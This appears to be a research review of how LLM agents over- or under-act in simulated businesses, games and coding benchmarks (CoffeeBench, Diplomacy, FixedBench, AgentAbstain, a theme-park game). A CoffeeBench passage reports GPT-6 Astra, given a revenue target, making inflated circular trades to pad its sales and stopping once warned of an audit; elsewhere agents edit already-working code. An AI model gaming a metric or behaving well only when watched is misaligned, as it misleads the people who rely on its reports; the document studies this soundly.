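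The drift began on day 26, day 66 and day 25 in the three runs. It appeared in every run, so it was a consistent tendency of this model in this set-up. The 40-day gap between starting days also makes it unlikely that a fixed date in the game's calendar triggered the drift. Two of the runs began drifting about two weeks before a festival that tripled consumer demand from day 40 to day 53. The festival's dates were public, so the firm had an obvious reason to become busier.

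Haiku did not stop completely. If it had been idle every day after the drift began, the three runs would have averaged about 51 idle days instead of 40. It must have acted on about a fifth of those days, and perhaps more if some of the idle days came before the drift. This intermittent activity looks different from Sonnet's behavior in the theme park, where Sonnet decided once to stop and kept to that decision.

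Sugiura and colleagues say the cause is unclear. Haiku may have been running out of room for its growing history, or it may have started copying its own recent waits, but the three runs can't separate these explanations. Testing them would require restarting the game from around day 26 and changing one thing at a time. The case is already useful for anyone who monitors agents, because a simple count of days without a trade would have revealed the problem within a week, when a supervisor who read only Haiku's reasoning would have found little wrong.

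### The November version

Sugiura and colleagues rewrote CoffeeBench in November 2026 and tested eight newer models. All eight beat the always-wait firm, as the June models had, but three earned less than the rule-following firm, which made $3,163. The always-wait firm lost $2,806 because it paid $2,700 in fixed costs and let 30 kg of starting coffee worth $176 expire, while earning only about $70 in interest on its unspent cash.

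Doing nothing also helps competitors. The rival roaster earned $15,700 when Roaster A only waited, compared with $3,500 or less when any of the eight models ran Roaster A.

The November paper and its appendices give each model's average number of actions per run, excluding waits, at its highest and lowest reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. They don't report idle days.

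| Model | Actions, highest effort | Net income, highest effort | Actions, lowest effort | Net income, lowest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 856 | $15,925 | 282 | $3,705 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,071 | $14,369 | 586 | $4,538 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,211 | $5,577 | 392 | $453 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 772 | $5,040 | 209 | −$543 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 968 | $3,559 | 621 | $5,559 |
| GLM-5.3 | 633 | $2,644 | 433 | $2,381 |
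| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 953 | $2,471 | 423 | $2,119 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 766 | −$210 | 1,106 | $4,164 |

At the highest effort, the models averaged between 7 and 13 actions a day. These averages make long idle spells unlikely for most of them but can't rule them out. Idle spells are most likely in the runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort, which averaged 766 actions with a standard deviation of 360, so at least one run had far fewer actions than another. An idle spell could explain the difference, but so could a bankruptcy that ended a run early. Sugiura and colleagues have published the full records, so anyone can check.

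Claude Haiku 5.5, the successor to Haiku 4.5, earned $5,040 at its highest effort. At its lowest, it took 2.3 actions a day and lost $543, close to what Haiku 4.5 had lost in June. At low effort, it seems to have traded little from start to finish, and it probably did not drift as Haiku 4.5 did. Its three low-effort runs had almost the same number of actions, with a standard deviation of 5, whereas a drift that began on day 25 in one run and day 66 in another would have produced very different totals.

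Newer models may no longer show idle drift, but these results don't establish that, because almost everything else changed between the two versions as well. The June agents called the market's functions directly. The November agents work in a computer terminal, where they can write scripts and keep notes, and they can hold up to a million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) of their own history before they have to summarise it. The market also became more lucrative, with the optimistic estimate for a roaster rising from $23,800 to $33,400.

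Only the comparison between effort levels keeps the model, market, software and memory the same. Haiku 5.5 took almost four times as many actions at its highest effort setting, so effort alone can change how much an agent does. This doesn't show that low effort caused the drift in June. A direct test would run Haiku 4.5 in the November game, or Haiku 5.5 in the June one.

### Busy agents that earn little

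Even if waiting costs money, busier agents don't necessarily earn more. In the June results, Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was very active but earned little, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer calls to the market's functions and earned more.

The November figures show the same thing. Claude Opus 5.5 took 41% more actions than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but its income was about a third of Sonnet's. Their revenue was similar, but after paying for goods, Sonnet kept 52% of it and Opus kept 24%. Sonnet sold its coffee at higher prices and bargained harder with farmers, paying about $4 per kg for beans when other models paid $5 to $7. Across the eight models at their highest effort, the number of actions accounts for only about a tenth of the differences in income.

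Seven of the eight models, however, earned more income at the effort setting where they took more actions. The exception was Kimi K3.1 Pro. More thinking probably improves an agent's decisions as well as leading it to act more, so this comparison can't show that the extra actions themselves raised income. It seems that a firm has to trade regularly to make a profit, but beyond that point its prices matter much more than how often it acts.

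The number of actions an agent takes can also differ from the number of decisions it makes. GPT-6 Astra issued more than half of its market commands from a script it had written, which could accept good offers, pay invoices and list stock in one go. It took 1,071 actions with 396 calls to the model, while Opus took 1,211 actions with 1,123 calls. Measured by model calls, Astra would appear to be the least active of the eight.

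### Holding still in Diplomacy

Researchers have also measured inactivity in board games. In Diplomacy, seven players control the armies and fleets of European powers and compete for cities and regions called supply centres. Each turn, players negotiate and then give each of their units an order, such as to move, support another unit or hold its position. A hold is a wait by a single unit, so a player can hold with some units while attacking with others.

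Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game. With their first prompt, Mistral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time. They then rewrote the prompt three times, each time pushing harder for attack:

| Prompt | Mistral-Small's hold rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.9% |
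| Clear order of priorities, own attacks first | 45.8% |
| Encouragement to take risks | 40.8% |
| Strongly aggressive, with targets to fill in | 24.1% |

The second rewrite of the prompt included the words "nearly every hold is a wasted turn". The last included the false claim that holding meant a win rate of zero. This evidently had an effect, as 66.1% of Mistral-Small's orders were moves with that prompt.

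Fewer holds coincided with better play. Devstral-Small, a similar model playing France, won three games out of ten with the original prompt and nine out of ten with the most aggressive one, which also led it to capture nearly twice as many supply centres. A difference that large is unlikely to be luck, even with ten games per prompt. But the new prompts also explained support orders and made the model name the centres it planned to take, so some of the improvement may have come from clearer instructions rather than from holding less.

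Some of the holds in the original 58.9% may have been correct, because a unit sometimes has to guard a supply centre, and Duffy and colleagues did not judge each hold separately. Other holds were not the model's choice. When a model took too long or gave an invalid order, the software tried again and then entered a hold for it. These failures probably explain only a small part of the hold rate, because the game rejected only 6% to 14% of the models' orders in the main tests. The rate fell sharply after a change of wording, which suggests that most of the holds came from a tendency that could be changed, not from a lack of ability.

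### Short turns in a new strategy game

Results from hexfolk, a two-player strategy game, give the clearest reason to read wait rates with care. Lucca (2026, *Legal Is Not Good*) wrote the game from scratch so that no model could have seen it in training. Each player starts with a city and a warrior on an island of hexagonal tiles, then collects money, trains units and captures villages. The game ends when one player takes the other's capital or after 30 rounds. A player can take several actions in a turn and finishes by choosing "end turn".

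Lucca tested small, cheap models and no frontier ones. When two of them could choose only from a numbered list of legal moves, "end turn" made up 52% of the actions of Llama 3.1 8B and 71% of those of Ministral 3B. It would be easy to read these figures as a strong liking for doing nothing. But every player has to end every turn, so even a very active one chooses the option about once a turn. If a player takes *a* other actions per turn, then

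share of "end turn" = 1 ÷ (a + 1)

A share of 52% therefore means about 0.9 other actions a turn, and 71% means about 0.4. An opponent that picked legal moves at random took 2.8 other actions a turn against the same models. The models passed while they had idle units and money to spend. Llama won only 10% of its 50 games against the random player, and Ministral won 2%.

"End turn" was always the last option on the list, which might have made the models choose it more often. Lucca tested this on local copies of Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by shuffling the list before every decision, and predicted that the share of "end turn" choices would fall by at least ten percentage points. It rose instead, from 32.5% to 39.5% for Llama and from 28.7% to 46.7% for Qwen, so the option's position did not cause the short turns.

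Short turns can't fully explain the losses either. With the list in its original order, Qwen took 2.7 actions a turn besides waiting, about as many as the random player, but won 30% of its games against that player, lost 40% and drew the rest. The local copy of Llama took about two and won 4%. Waiting less would not have been enough to make these models good players, because many of the actions they did take were no better than random ones.

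## Do agents also act when they should hold back?

Several experiments have found action bias in language models, meaning that they act or change course when holding still would be better. Some examples come from an agent that waited on more than 40% of its turns in the theme park. A general pull towards inaction would not explain these errors, because it would make models hold still too often in every kind of task.

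### Hasty decisions in the theme park

That agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also repeatedly built an attraction and sold it immediately. Grok 4 did this too, but less often. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues point out that each build and sale loses about 33% of the price and leaves the park with nothing new.

In one game, Grok 4 put a souvenir shop near the entrance, an excellent spot because these shops depend on passing guests. The shop took in only $30 from two guests in a day and cost $172 to stock. Grok 4 sold it for $165, $85 less than it had paid. It could have used the same day's action to order less stock, which would have cut the losses and kept the shop.

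Grok 4 also surveyed its guests often, in some games about once every five turns. A park like the one in the recorded game state from day 5 would make a profit of $455 in five days, less than the $500 it costs to survey one guest. The surveys sometimes helped, because Grok 4 responded to complaints by hiring a clown or building a drink shop.

In Sonnet's games, acting too soon and waiting too long seem to have had a common cause. According to Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, the same panicky reactions, along with poor building sites, helped lead it to give up on growth. A preference for inaction would explain why it waited too long but not why it acted too soon.

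Knowing less about the game may also encourage hasty moves. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues withheld the manual, GPT-5 sold attractions more readily instead of moving them or adjusting their stock. In medium mode, with notes from a practice session but no manual, it repeatedly built attractions and demolished them for underperforming. It scored 0.77% of the human ceiling, versus 3.52% with neither notes nor manual. The reason is unclear, though one of its notes recommended a Ferris wheel, a poor early purchase.

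### Changing numbers in a group game

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) measured how often players stick with a choice. In the game, each member of a group picks a number, and the group tries to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. The players can't talk or see one another's choices. After each round, they all learn either whether the total was too high or too low, or exactly how far off it was. The game ends when the group hits the target or after 15 rounds.

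Keeping the same number can be very useful here. Suppose two players both pick 25 and the target is 70, so they are 20 too low. If each adds 20, the total becomes 90, which is 20 too high. If both then subtract 20, they are back where they started. They would finish in the second round if one player kept 25 and the other moved to 45. Adding 10 each would also work, but only if both players thought of it.

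The study tested DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all from 2024 or 2025, and compared them with human results that Goldstone and Michael Roberts published in 2011. The human data covered 18 sessions of ten games each, with groups of 2 to 17 people. The models played with the same group sizes and targets.

In the models' games, all or nearly all players often changed their numbers from round to round at the start, and they kept changing them far more than people did. People in groups of four or more changed their numbers much less as the total approached the target. When the feedback gave the exact error, 4% of people in the smallest groups, 12% in medium groups and 19% in the largest kept one number for a whole game, but none of the models' players ever did.

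The models also made changes that were too large. If a group's total was 20 too low, the ideal response was to raise it by 20. On average, human groups would have raised it by about 15 and groups of models by about 28. Overshooting keeps a group swinging back and forth around the target.

But frequent switching did not always hurt performance. When small groups learned only whether they were too high or too low, every model needed fewer rounds on average than people. DeepSeek-V3, prompted to reason step by step, averaged 6.7 rounds, compared with 9.3 for people. Copies of one model often choose similar numbers, so a small group of them may search almost like a single player. Large groups with exact feedback were much harder for most models. People solved half of these games and DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 45%, but Llama 3.3 solved at most 5%.

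Maini and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train another model, Qwen2.5-14B, to switch less, with GPT-4.1 mini judging each answer. The model gained a point for keeping its previous number and giving a coherent reason, lost a quarter of a point for keeping it without a coherent reason, and scored zero for changing it.

The model almost never kept its number at the start of training and almost always kept it by the end. Versions saved partway through training kept their numbers some of the time, and groups of these versions often did best, solving more games in fewer rounds. More training was not better because the model was rewarded only for keeping its number, never for reaching the target. If every player keeps its number, the group can't correct its total. Each result comes from only 15 games, but the change in switching was so large that training clearly can move a model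 from switching too often to switching too rarely.

### Raising one's own bid

Some models also keep acting when they are already winning. In Cattle Trade, a version of a 1985 card game, four players auction and barter animal cards to collect sets of four. In each round of an auction, every bidder names a price or passes, and the auction ends when they all pass in the same round. The highest bidder can pass safely because a rival's bid would start another round.

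In *Cattle Trade*, Müller and Müller (2026) counted how often players raised their own bid when nobody else had bid since. They tested seven inexpensive language models and three simple programs that followed fixed rules.

| Player | Share of bids that raised the player's own standing bid |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 74.6% |
| Rule-following programs | 58.7% to 67.0% |
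| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.8% |

In one auction, DeepSeek v3.2 raised its bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds in which it was the only bidder. It may have mistaken its own last bid for a rival's.

The programs also raised their own bids most of the time, and one of them finished second overall, so the three high percentages alone are not strong evidence of action bias. One possible reason to raise is that the auctioneer can keep the card by paying the highest bidder the amount of the bid, so a higher bid makes keeping the card more expensive. Müller and Müller therefore treat the figures as a tendency to raise, which may be a mistake in some auctions and a deliberate choice in others. A low figure did not guarantee good play either, as Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely raised its own bid and ranked ninth of the ten players.

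The differences between models are harder to explain away, since all seven had the same prompt and rules. The figure for Sonnet is the least certain because Sonnet played only 14 games, while the others played about 50.

### Unneeded changes to code

Stronger evidence of action bias comes from programming. Unlike a game agent, a coding agent doesn't manage a changing world over many days, but it can choose to leave a program alone. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built the FixedBench test from 200 real bug reports. They fixed each bug before the agent started, so the right response was to leave the working code unchanged. Agents could add tests or edit documentation without penalty.

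The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B. They made unneeded changes in 35% to 65% of cases, even though they could run the code and see the repair in the project's history.

Gloaguen and colleagues then gave two of the models different instructions. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code alone.

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
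|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first, then fix it or, if it is gone, make no changes | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Reproducing a bug means running the program and making the reported fault happen. Instructions that only asked for this did not help Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Both models improved a lot when the instructions also said to make no changes if the bug was gone, and they remained about as good at repairing real bugs.

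The instructions that worked best on repaired code also made both models more likely to leave broken code alone. In another 150 tasks, a weaker model had tried and failed to repair the code, so the agent still had work to do. With only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left this code alone in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the instructions, the figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

Even the lower figures are hard to explain by a simple bias toward action, because models with only that bias would not have left so much broken code untouched. With the same bug report and no further instructions, both models left broken code alone more often than working code, though the two sets of tasks differ and Sonnet's gap is small enough to be chance. The models seem to have had trouble detecting whether the repair worked.

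That trouble is only part of the explanation, because the agents sometimes recognised that a bug was gone and changed the code anyway. Gloaguen and colleagues had another model label what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. When told only to reproduce and fix the bug, Sonnet recognised that it was gone in 79.5% of runs but left the code alone in 65.5%. When also told that making no changes was an option, it recognised that the bug was gone in 81.0% of runs and left the code alone in 80.5%. The extra instruction therefore mainly affected whether Sonnet changed the code, rather than whether it noticed that the bug was gone.

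More reasoning did not solve the problem. GPT-5.4 mini left the repaired code alone in 61.5% of cases at its lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at its highest, a difference within the margin of error. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a related failure, in which coding agents keep trying after their own tool results show that they cannot succeed.

Agents show a similar imbalance in tasks such as booking travel and managing files. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, the agent should do as asked. The other version has one change, such as a missing detail or a contradiction, so the agent should decline or ask a question. Across 17 models, agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that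 the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

Part of the gap comes from a strict scoring rule. Agents failed if they held back from the critical action without saying that they were declining. This happened in 17.8% of the runs that called for restraint.

### What separates the two errors?

The best-supported explanation is the wording of instructions, because researchers have varied it while keeping the model and the task the same. In FixedBench, telling GPT-5.4 mini to edit the code made it change working code more often, and telling it when to make no changes made it do so less often. In Diplomacy, prompts that encouraged attacks cut Mistral-Small's hold orders by more than half. Both needless action and needless waiting therefore vary with what the instructions imply about success.

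General advice may help less. In the group number game, Maini and colleagues told players to develop a steady role and to react less if the others seemed to overreact, and also gave players the group's total. With these changes, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash needed more rounds in small groups with exact feedback, while Llama 3.3 needed fewer.

It might also matter whether waiting is an explicit option. The theme park and CoffeeBench both list a wait action, and some of their agents waited far too much. The number game has no "stay" command. Players must send a number every round and can hold still only by repeating the last one, which the models seldom did. FixedBench tests this idea directly for code, since its two prompts that begin with reproducing the bug differ mainly in whether they offer the option of making no changes. For games, the idea remains a conjecture because none of the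 studies compared the same game with and without a listed wait action. Cattle Trade is a partial counterexample, since players could pass in every round and three models usually raised anyway.

Agents may also be noticing only immediate costs, though this too is conjecture. A new ride in the theme park costs money at once, while the income lost by waiting never appears in the accounts. Changing a number in the group game has no direct penalty. An agent that noticed only immediate costs would therefore wait too much in the first game and switch too much in the second. This explanation fits poorly with DeepSeek v3.2 bidding against itself up to 850.

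Liu and colleagues came closest to testing whether agents hold back more when an action could do real damage. They compared tasks that change something, such as sending money, with tasks that only ask for a report. When agents should have held back, they declined in 63.0% of the first group and 62.0% of the second, so the possibility of damage apparently made no difference. But the two groups contained different tasks, and a proper test would vary the stakes within one task.

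Models clearly differ in how readily they act. In the theme park, GPT-5 hardly ever waited, while Sonnet 4.5 waited on a large share of its turns. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better when it should hold back (79.0%) than when it should act (76.5%). Gemini 3 Flash leaned furthest towards action, scoring 43.6% when it should hold back and 91.7% when it should act.

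A model's tendency in one task doesn't reliably predict its behaviour in another. Gemini 3 Flash raised its own bid in Cattle Trade much less often than three other models, and Sonnet 4.5 made both errors within a single game. Liu and colleagues found that successive Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, whereas successive GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back.

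Training may explain some of these differences. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that coding models act too readily because most of their reinforcement learning tasks require a change to the code. The number-game experiment makes this plausible, because rewarding one kind of choice was enough to reverse a model's behaviour. But that reward was designed to change the behaviour, and neither team tested what had caused the original habit. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on different mixtures of tasks that do and don't require a change, and compare how often each copy makes either error.

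## Which useful options do agents leave unused?

An agent can act every day and still use only a small part of what a game offers. In the theme park, GPT-5 hardly ever waited, but in some medium-mode games it did no research and built nothing above the yellow tier. Expert human players typically unlock at least the blue tier of every type of ride, shop and staff, according to Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues. These players could practise as much as they liked, and they probably wouldn't keep paying for so much research if most of it were useless, though their habits don't prove that each unlock pays for itself.

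### Staff and shops

The agents mostly researched rides. Only GPT-5 and Grok 4 researched shops, in fewer than a third of their games, and GPT-5 did so only when it had notes from a practice session. Staff research was even rarer. GPT-5, again with practice notes, unlocked blue janitors and mechanics in only one game, which shows that the research command accepts staff topics although its manual entry omits them.

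The manual's prices indicate when a blue janitor is worth having. A yellow janitor earns $25 a day and a blue one $100. Each cleaning action also uses $1 of supplies. A completely clean tile normally scores 1, and one action adds 0.028 to a tile's score if the janitor is yellow and 0.075 if the janitor is blue. Restoring one full point of cleanliness therefore costs

1 ÷ 0.028 ≈ 36 dollars with a yellow janitor

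1 ÷ 0.075 ≈ 13 dollars with a blue one.

The blue janitor costs $75 more in salary but saves about $22 per point of cleaning, so it is cheaper once the park needs more than about 3.4 points a day. It also walks twice as fast and leaves tiles cleaner. In the recorded game state from day 5, the park had 30 guests and the janitor restored only 0.05 points all day, so a park that small doesn't need a better janitor.

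GPT-5's parks were large enough to need better staff. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues describe attendance that swung from day to day. A crowd left the park dirty, so fewer guests came the next day, the janitors caught up, and the crowd returned. The yellow mechanics couldn't keep up with breakdowns either. GPT-5 responded by building more rides. It could have researched better staff, or hired more yellow janitors without research, although each hire would have used up a day's action. Skipping staff research looks like a mistake in these parks, though it may not have been one in the small parks that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 built.

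The case for better shops also depends on the number of guests. A yellow drink shop makes at most $3 on each drink. A blue one makes up to $5 but costs $2,250, of which the player loses $765 on resale. The extra $2 per drink covers that loss after 383 sales. At the 18 drinks a day in the recorded state, this takes three weeks, not counting the research. With ten times as many customers it takes a little over two days. (Guests may buy fewer blue drinks, because each one quenches more thirst.)

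In its practice session, where every tier was available, Gemini noted that replacing a busy drink shop with a blue one greatly increased guests and revenue. The note is weak evidence of this advantage, because the agents' practice notes often credited the latest action with changes that had other causes. Still, Gemini never researched shops in its scored games, even with that note in its prompt.

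Clowns need no research, but the four stronger models, which exclude GPT-5 Nano and Qwen3-VL, differed widely in how often they hired them. Sonnet 4.5 never hired one, Gemini rarely did, GPT-5 usually did, and Grok 4 once employed about five before firing some. Clowns bring in money only indirectly, by raising the park's rating and keeping guests in the park longer. The average guest in the recorded state spent $6.95, so covering a clown's $60 wage takes about nine extra guests a day, or somewhat fewer if existing guests also spend more. Nine more guests would be a 30% increase for a park with 30 visitors, compared with 6% for one with 150.

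Grok 4's practice notes suggest that a clown can have a large effect. On a clown's second day, attendance rose from 79 to 142 and the park's rating nearly doubled. This was one park on two days, so something else may have contributed. Sonnet never tried a clown, and neither the wage nor the size of the park easily explains why, since its medium-mode parks ended at more than $24,000 on average on two of the three layouts.

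### Improvements that cost nothing

Agents neglect some options even when they are free, so price can't be the reason. Sonnet often sold and rebuilt rides instead of moving them, and Gemini did so less often. Moving a ride is free and takes one action, while selling and rebuilding it takes two actions, leaves the park without the ride for a day, and loses $340 on a yellow roller coaster or $6,120 on a blue one.

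The manual describes the move command without mentioning that it is free, so an agent might assume there is a charge. Trying the command once would show that there isn't. GPT-5 had the same manual and was generally able to move attractions it had built where guests couldn't reach them.

Water is another free benefit, because each water tile next to a ride adds 1 to the ride's excitement, which helps the park's rating. A yellow carousel normally has an excitement of 1. Beside two water tiles it has 3, the same as a yellow roller coaster, which costs four times as much. This rule is explicit in the manual, yet Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that the agents often made poor use of water in their parks.

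A waterside tile isn't always the best choice, because guests also dislike long walks. An agent has to weigh the water bonus against walking distance, and even GPT-5 was bad at judging distances along a winding path. Agents may therefore have passed up some waterside tiles more from poor spatial reasoning than from indifference to a free bonus.

### Research that led to nothing

Agents also paid for options and then never used them. For example, models other than GPT-5 researched the blue roller coaster but almost never built it. GPT-5 placed at least one of everything it unlocked, but in one game it didn't build its first blue coaster until 16 turns after unlocking it.

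In most games, the other models never came close to affording the coaster. In 11 of the 15 combinations of these five models with the three medium-mode layouts, the average park was worth less than the coaster's $18,000 price on the last day, counting cash, research credit and the resale value of everything in it. The agent in most such games could not have built the coaster, and its mistake was its earlier choice of what to research, because the manual had listed the price from the start.

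A blue carousel, at a twelfth of the price, would have been a much more realistic goal for a small park.

The final score includes a credit for part of the money spent on failed research. A day of slow research lowers the score by only $500, because the credit covers most of its cost, whereas a day of fast research lowers it by $26,000. But players can't spend the credit during the game. When a park has a few thousand dollars, research does most of its damage by using up cash that could have bought rides.

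### Help already in the prompt

Agents sometimes failed to use information already in their prompts. During practice, each agent wrote notes that remained in its prompt. At step 20, Grok 4 noted that the game rejects attractions placed on path tiles. At step 40 it again tried to place an attraction on a path tile and wrote the same note, although its prompt already contained the rule in both the manual and the first note.

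The coding agents that edited already repaired programs also left available help unused, since the repair was in the project's history. Neither case shows how often agents overlook help in general. Grok 4's repeated error is a single example, and a coding agent may never have opened the history. A more direct experiment would place a working solution where the agent is certain to see it, count how often the agent uses it, and compare the results with those from runs without it.

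### Commands in the coffee market

CoffeeBench covers unused options more fully because Sugiura and colleagues counted every command. The table shows part of their November 2026 results, in average uses per 90-day run at each model's highest reasoning effort. It lists the models from highest to lowest income.

| Model | Market summary | Dashboard | Offers to buy | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
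| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17 | 52 | 119 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 166 | 135 | 134 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 29 | 156 | 108 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 87 | 121 | 49 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 14 | 38 | 81 | 261 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 1 | 64 | 104 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 55 | 133 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 | 22 | 82 | 117 |

The market summary shows recent consumer sales, which a roaster can't otherwise see. It also includes a weather forecast, which every firm already receives each morning. The three highest-earning models checked the summary most often. This fits the idea that weaker models neglect useful information, but with eight models and about twenty commands, at least one such pattern could easily appear by chance.

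An unused option can have a good substitute. One example is the dashboard, which combines offers, bills and other business details in one view. GPT-6 Astra relied on it and looked up offers separately only about three times per run. GLM-5.3 almost never opened the dashboard, but it looked up offers 72 times and unpaid bills 40 times. Separate lookups take longer, because each one uses half an hour of a ten-hour business day. But no model averaged more than 14 of the 20 possible actions a day, so the extra lookups probably did GLM-5.3 little harm.

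Agents were right to leave the roaster's capacity upgrade almost completely unused. It costs $2,500 and raises the roaster's daily limit from 50 kg of beans to 90 kg. Only GPT-6 Astra ever issued the command, in one run. The two farms together produce at most 80 kg a day, so a roaster that buys half of the beans needs to process only 40 kg. Skipping the upgrade lowered an agent's action coverage but left it $2,500 better off, unless it could win far more than half of the supply.

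Messages are a less obvious case. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 sent 140 messages per run and earned the most, while Kimi K2.6 sent 14 and earned little. Sugiura and colleagues suggested that frequent communication contributed to success. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a partial exception, as it sent only 16 messages but opened about 90 and earned a mid-range income.

In the November results, Sonnet 5.5 earned the most and sent the fewest messages, while Kimi K3.1 Pro sent seven times as many and earned less than a quarter as much. These results don't support a rule that more messages are better. Firms can also bargain through their offers, and Sonnet made 119 offers per run, so its few messages don't mean that it was passing up trade.

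### Silence between rival roasters

The rules let any firm write to any other, but the models hardly ever wrote to the competing roaster. The five models that Sugiura and colleagues examined most closely in June sent it at most one message per run on average. In the main November runs, none of the eight models sent it any.

The June paper treated this silence as a missed opportunity. It suggested that the models had not discovered how to coordinate with a competitor, and listed coordinating prices with the other roaster as one strategy that might raise income. In November, Sugiura and colleagues instead interpreted the silence as an absence of misconduct.

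The two roasters could have earned much more if they had agreed to charge higher prices. When Claude Opus 5.5 ran Roaster A, the roasters earned about $5,200 between them, while the two retailers earned $35,800. Because Opus sold its coffee cheaply, much of the gain went to the retailers.

But competition law in most countries forbids firms to fix prices with their rivals. If a model's job is to run a business lawfully, it is right to stay silent on prices, and the lost income shouldn't count as a failure. Firms can have legitimate reasons to talk, such as selling surplus beans to each other, but the market displays every listing publicly, so an honest roaster loses little by never writing to its competitor.

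It is harder to tell whether the models chose to stay silent or never thought of making contact. Tests with a different goal offer a clue. In June, Sugiura and colleagues gave models a revenue target of $50,000 and warned them that they would lose their role if they missed it. The researchers saw no circular trading, in which firms pass goods around to inflate their sales.

In November, GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters for 30 days, again with a revenue target. It made circular trades at inflated prices in all three runs. When a warning of an outside audit was added to the prompt, it made none in three runs. A sentence prohibiting such trades had the same effect.

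Astra could evidently find a scheme that needs a willing partner, so its silence in ordinary runs probably wasn't due to a lack of ability. But those runs don't prove that it was showing restraint, because the ordinary goal is profit, and circular trades raise revenue without adding profit. A closer test would have the rival propose a minimum price and record whether the agent agrees, refuses or ignores the message. Searching the agents' reasoning in the published records might also show whether any of them considered a price agreement and rejected it.

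### Using fewer options over time

An agent may try many options early and then stop using most of them. CEO-Bench, the 500-day simulation of a software company, offers 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 explored widely at first and became more passive once it had built up cash. Claude Opus 4.7 focused sooner on cutting spending and preserving cash, while Claude Fable 5 was still adjusting its strategy late in the run.

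Customers' tastes drift in this game, and competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect. An option that isn't worth its price in the first month may become essential later. Opus 4.8 started with more customers than Fable 5 but lost them all partway through, while Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base throughout.

A single coverage figure for the whole run would miss this change, because it would still include Opus 4.8's early exploration. Measuring coverage month by month would show when an agent stopped using its options. Using fewer options is not necessarily worse, because the score is the cash left on the last day and going bankrupt ends the game. Opus 4.8 was one of only three models to finish above its starting balance, so saving its cash may have been better than spending it badly.

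### Why an option goes unused

An agent may leave a useful option unused because it doesn't notice the option, underestimates its value or can't afford it. Each cause needs a different remedy, but a researcher can't tell them apart by counting actions. The researcher needs a record of every turn that includes the available options, their prices, the cash left after upcoming bills and the agent's written thoughts.

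| Reason | What to look for in the record | Change that should lead to use |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | The agent has enough cash but never mentions the option | A reminder that the option exists |
| Undervaluing | The agent considers the option and rejects it for a worse one | Evidence of what the option earns |
| Being unable to afford it | The price exceeds the spare cash whenever the option would help | More cash |

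In the theme-park game, agents that researched the blue coaster had clearly noticed it, but most could never have paid for it. Lack of money can't explain why Sonnet didn't move rides, and it probably doesn't explain why Sonnet never hired a $60 clown. Sonnet either overlooked these options or undervalued them. Reading its thoughts from the turns when it sold a ride or had long queues would help determine which.

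GPT-5's staff research is harder to explain. GPT-5 unlocked better staff only after practice. Practice may have taught it the value of research, or, as Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues point out, its parks may have done better early on and so could afford research sooner. Giving GPT-5 extra cash without the practice notes would distinguish between these explanations. This would be easy to arrange because the game's practice mode already has a command that fills the park's account.

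An agent may also avoid an option because it believes the option is forbidden. The manual's faulty entry on staff research could have made that research seem forbidden, and contact with competitors could have seemed forbidden too. Correcting the entry and rerunning the games would test whether the entry had this effect.

Testing whether a reminder helps an agent use an overlooked option requires a control, because the agent may treat any reminder as an instruction. Researchers could also remind the agent of a useless option, such as CoffeeBench's capacity upgrade for a roaster that buys half the beans. If the agent bought the upgrade just as readily, its response to the useful reminder would be weak evidence that it had overlooked the useful option before.

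## Why do agents keep buying the same kind of item?

All the language models in the theme-park study preferred rides to shops and staff when they chose what to research, and they picked roller coasters most often. GPT-5 also bought a narrow range of items. In some games it built as many as ten copies of one ride, typically a yellow or blue roller coaster. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues mention a general lack of ride diversity but don't publish purchase counts by type, so readers can't calculate item concentration (the sum of each type's squared share of purchases) from their results.

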